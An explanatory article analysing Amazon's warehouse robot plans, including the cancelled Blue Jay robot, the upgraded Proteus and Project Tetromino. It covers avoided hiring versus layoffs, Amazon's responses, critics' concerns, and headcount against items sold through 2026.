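An avoided hire is a job that never opens. If a warehouse with 1,000 workers would need 1,500 to handle next year's orders, but robots let it manage with 1,000, the company has avoided 500 hires and dismissed nobody. Press coverage often blurred the difference between avoided hires and layoffs. Nusca (2025), in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*, correctly described the 160,000 as people Amazon would avoid hiring, but the headline suggests that robots would replace current workers.

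The difference matters less at Amazon's warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, which had about 4,000 workers and where existing jobs would disappear. An internal analysis projected that after Amazon installs the robots, the building would process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people, so each remaining worker would account for up to 57% more items. Amazon planned no layoffs there and intended to shrink the workforce by not replacing people who leave. If, hypothetically, 30% of the staff left in a year, Amazon could cut all 1,200 jobs in that time without dismissing anyone. It also expected to rely more on temporary workers there. Amazon told the Times that the final number could change and that some buildings would have more employees after such a conversion.

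When a company reduces its workforce through attrition, current workers keep their jobs but job seekers find fewer openings. The Times interviewed a 28-year-old man living near the Stone Mountain warehouse who had passed Amazon's initial screening but had not seen a job listed there for five months, even though he used a program that refreshed the hiring page every ten seconds. His search alone can't show that robots were the reason, but a lack of listings is how job seekers would experience avoided hiring.

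The layoffs Amazon has confirmed since then mostly affected other kinds of work. They included the corporate cuts of 2025 and early 2026 and smaller cuts in the robotics unit in March. In October 2026 Amazon laid off hundreds more people, including customer service, seller support and retail engineering staff (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*).

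### Amazon's reply

Amazon told the Times that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. Kelly Nantel, a spokeswoman, said they reflected the view of one group inside the company. She also said Amazon planned to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holidays, but the company would not say how many of those jobs were permanent.

The first part of this reply is reasonable for the 75% goal and the savings estimates, because a robotics department has a strong incentive to predict large savings from robots. It is less convincing for the 600,000 figure, since executives had presented the underlying goal to the board. The holiday hiring doesn't settle the question either, because a company can hire 250,000 people each autumn and still need fewer permanent workers.

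Udit Madan, who leads Amazon's operations worldwide, made a better argument. He said Amazon had long used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, for example by opening delivery depots in rural areas. Amazon's history partly supports him, since its US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025 while it was adding robots. But orders also grew enormously in those years. The robotics team's stated aim was to "flatten Amazon's hiring curve" over the following ten years, so past job growth is weak evidence of how its plan would affect employment.

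Amazon's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025) presented the robot as helping employees and promised training programs to prepare them for more technical work. Tye Brady had made a similar case earlier that year, when he told a Fortune conference that robots would replace tasks, not people. "We will never run out of things to do for our employees," he said, according to Nusca.

There are few of the better jobs. Shreveport has more than 160 robotics technicians, about 8% of its staff, who earn at least $24.45 an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, almost 5,000 people went through Amazon's apprenticeship in mechatronics, which teaches them to maintain robotic equipment. That is about 3% of the number of hires Amazon hoped to avoid by 2027.

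Fortune (2025) pressed an interviewee on whether a warehouse with many more robots would need fewer people. He insisted it could have a thousand employees or more, because a building that handles more orders also produces more errors for people to fix, and more robots need more technicians. He may be right about a single building, but his claim is also compatible with the leaked plan. He expected sales per employee to rise, and a company whose buildings each handle more orders needs fewer buildings or fewer new workers to grow.

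The documents also contained suggestions to replace words such as "automation" and "A.I." with "advanced technology", and "robot" with "cobot". Amazon denied insisting on such language. Its Blue Jay announcement a day later used "AI" and "robotics" throughout, which supports the denial.

### What the critics feared

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, told the Times that if the plans worked, Amazon would become "a net job destroyer, not a net job creator". He expected other companies to copy whatever Amazon made profitable. If he is right, far more jobs are at stake than those at Amazon.

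Acemoglu's concern draws on *Robots and Jobs* (2020), in which he and Pascual Restrepo compared US local labor markets that were more and less exposed to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points. They estimated that robots had eliminated about 400,000 US jobs. Comparing whole labor markets also captures jobs that robots create in other local businesses, which a count inside one factory would miss. But these were mostly factory robots, many of them in the car industry, and the study period ended before Amazon bought Kiva. A welding arm and a machine that carries shelves do not replace the same amount of labor, so multiplying the result by Amazon's million robots would not give a meaningful estimate of jobs lost.

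In a letter on October 28, 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, what the company would do for the "many hundreds of thousands of workers" it would replace (Sanders, 2025). He asked whether they would get severance pay, health care and a secure retirement plan, and who would buy Amazon's products if large companies replaced tens of millions of workers.

Sanders treated avoided hires as dismissals. Severance pay doesn't help people Amazon never hires, and it does little for a workforce that shrinks because people leave on their own. His question about who benefits from the savings has more merit. He cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that warehouse robots would save Amazon $2 billion to $4 billion a year from 2027. Amazon's own figure of $12.6 billion averages $4.2 billion a year, which is slightly above the top of that range and starts two years earlier.

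The criticism also concerned race. The Times reported that Amazon's warehouse workers are about three times as likely to be Black as a typical American worker, so losing these jobs would affect Black workers particularly hard.

### What Amazon automated next

Amazon's spending and announcements in 2026 mostly suggest that the end of Blue Jay did not make the company more cautious about robots in general. In July, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. That total includes robots, but most of it is for AI, and Amazon raised it because memory chips were expensive, so by itself it is weak evidence about robots.

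In June 2026, Amazon presented an upgraded version of Proteus, a mobile robot that moves carts, as part of a €10 billion ($11.6 billion) investment in its European warehouses. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reported that the existing Proteus worked only in the dock areas of 25 US sites and moved up to nearly 400 kilograms. The new version can cross the whole warehouse floor and move about 590 kilograms (1,300 pounds). Employees tell it what they need in ordinary language, and it works out the route and timing. It is due in Europe in the first half of 2027.

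Amazon also planned to install STARK, a tote-handling system it first tried in Barcelona, at 15 European sites by 2027. It said it would open more than 25 sub-same-day sites in Europe in 2026, so Blue Jay's cancellation did not stop it from building the kind of warehouse the robot was for.

However, Proteus and STARK move carts and containers, so they are not substitutes for a machine that handles loose products. Better evidence about product handling comes from GeekWire, which reported in August that Amazon planned to more than double its fleet of robotic arms in 2026. Amazon may have lost time in automating the combination of tasks Blue Jay was meant to do, and the Orbital sites that are to use Blue Jay's technology will probably not open before 2027.

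GeekWire's article was mainly about Project Tetromino, an internal plan for "fully automated" delivery stations that Business Insider had found in a planning document. Delivery stations are still mostly manual, with workers sorting parcels, bagging them and setting them out for drivers. *Amazon is developing fully automated last-mile delivery stations* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend $103 million on a pilot in 2028, build five more stations in 2029 at around $85 million each, and add ten in 2030. The stations would process packages about 2.5 times as fast as current ones.

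The startup Boxbot, whose equipment Amazon might use, advertises a much larger gain, up to ten times the speed of manual methods. Both figures can be right because Amazon counts roughly 40 separate processes in a delivery station, and Boxbot's machines only store packages and put them in order for loading. If steps that take two-thirds of the working time become ten times faster and the rest stay the same, the whole job becomes 2.5 times faster.

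Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser called the reported details "inaccurate" and said they did not reflect current plans, but he described the project as one of many early-stage concepts, so it seems to exist. The costs and dates are much less certain because they all come from one document that Business Insider saw. Amazon could also drop the robot before it is due in 2028, since it quickly dropped Blue Jay even after building it.

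### More items, few more employees

Amazon had 1,595,000 employees at the end of June 2026, five months after it stopped Blue Jay. Its quarterly results (Amazon, 2026) allow a comparison between this headcount and the number of items it sold.

| Quarter | Employees | Change in employees from a year earlier | Change in items sold from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 1,560,000 | +3% | +8% |
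| April–June 2025 | 1,546,000 | +1% | +12% |
| July–September 2025 | 1,578,000 | +2% | +11% |
| October–December 2025 | 1,576,000 | +1% | +12% |
| January–March 2026 | 1,575,000 | +1% | +15% |
| April–June 2026 | 1,595,000 | +3% | +17% |

The last figure for items is probably a little too high, because Amazon's forecast for the following quarter suggests that Prime Day, its big summer sale, moved from July to June in 2026. The first quarter of 2026 is a safer comparison, and in that quarter Amazon sold about 14% more items per employee than a year before. To double its sales between 2024 and 2033 without adding workers, it would need a gain of only about 8% a year.

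Amazon is growing roughly in line with the leaked plan, but robots may not be the main reason. The employee count is worldwide and leaves out contractors and temporary staff, and the item count includes digital products and goods that outside sellers ship themselves. Sales of groceries and household basics are also growing faster than Amazon's other sales, and five cheap items in one bag take less work to pack and deliver than five separate orders.

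The total also includes corporate employees, so it doesn't show what happened to warehouse jobs. Daily Sabah's *Amazon earnings beat estimates on surging cloud growth* put the number of corporate employees at about 350,000 in the autumn of 2025, and Amazon then announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts. If all those people had left by June 2026 and Amazon had not replaced them, the rest of its workforce grew by about 79,000 in a year, or almost 7%. Most non-corporate employees work in warehouses, deliveries and shops, so Amazon was probably still adding warehouse workers, but much more slowly than its orders were growing.

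Amazon also plans to hire more people for the holidays. CBS News' *Amazon says it will hire 300,000 workers for seasonal jobs this year* (2026) reported that planned US hires were up 20% from 2025 and included part-time and full-time jobs as well as seasonal ones. The increase suggests that Amazon is not running out of work for people, and it is consistent with the company's aim of depending more on temporary staff at Stone Mountain.

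### How many jobs could Blue Jay have replaced?

Staffing at same-day sites gives an upper estimate of the jobs Blue Jay could have replaced. By Phenomenal World's figures, there are 79 sites with about 120 stowers and pickers each, or about 9,500 jobs. If Blue Jay had done three-quarters of this work at every site, it would have replaced about 7,100 jobs, equal to 4% of the 160,000 hires Amazon hoped to avoid by 2027. If Amazon doubled the number of sites, the figure would be 14,200, or 9%.

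The estimate overstates Blue Jay's effect in most respects. The robot would have needed people to maintain it and deal with its mistakes, and Amazon probably would not have installed it at every existing site. But Blue Jay was also supposed to consolidate orders, which could have replaced some work at the packing stations. Even with these corrections, Blue Jay was not central to the plan.

The cancellation doesn't permanently protect these jobs either. If Flex Cell reaches Amazon's warehouses in 2027 or 2028 and does the same work, people will have kept that work for a year or two longer. If Flex Cell fails too, they may keep it for much longer.

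### The strain on workers

The people who kept this work still had to do the reaching and lifting that Blue Jay was supposed to reduce. It is uncertain whether the robot would have made them safer. The *ILR Review* study found fewer serious injuries but more minor ones in Amazon's robotic warehouses. By its percentages, a warehouse that started with 100 of each would end up with 60 serious injuries and 177 minor ones, raising the total from 200 to 237.

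Most of the robots in those buildings carried shelves, whereas a robotic arm takes over some of the reaching, so the result may differ. But an arm can create new repetitive work. A person feeding three of Amazon's Vulcan stowing robots does not have to crouch or climb a ladder, but has to check products and put them on a conveyor, handling almost three times as many as someone stowing by hand. Amazon did not publish how many items an hour an employee working beside Blue Jay would have handled.
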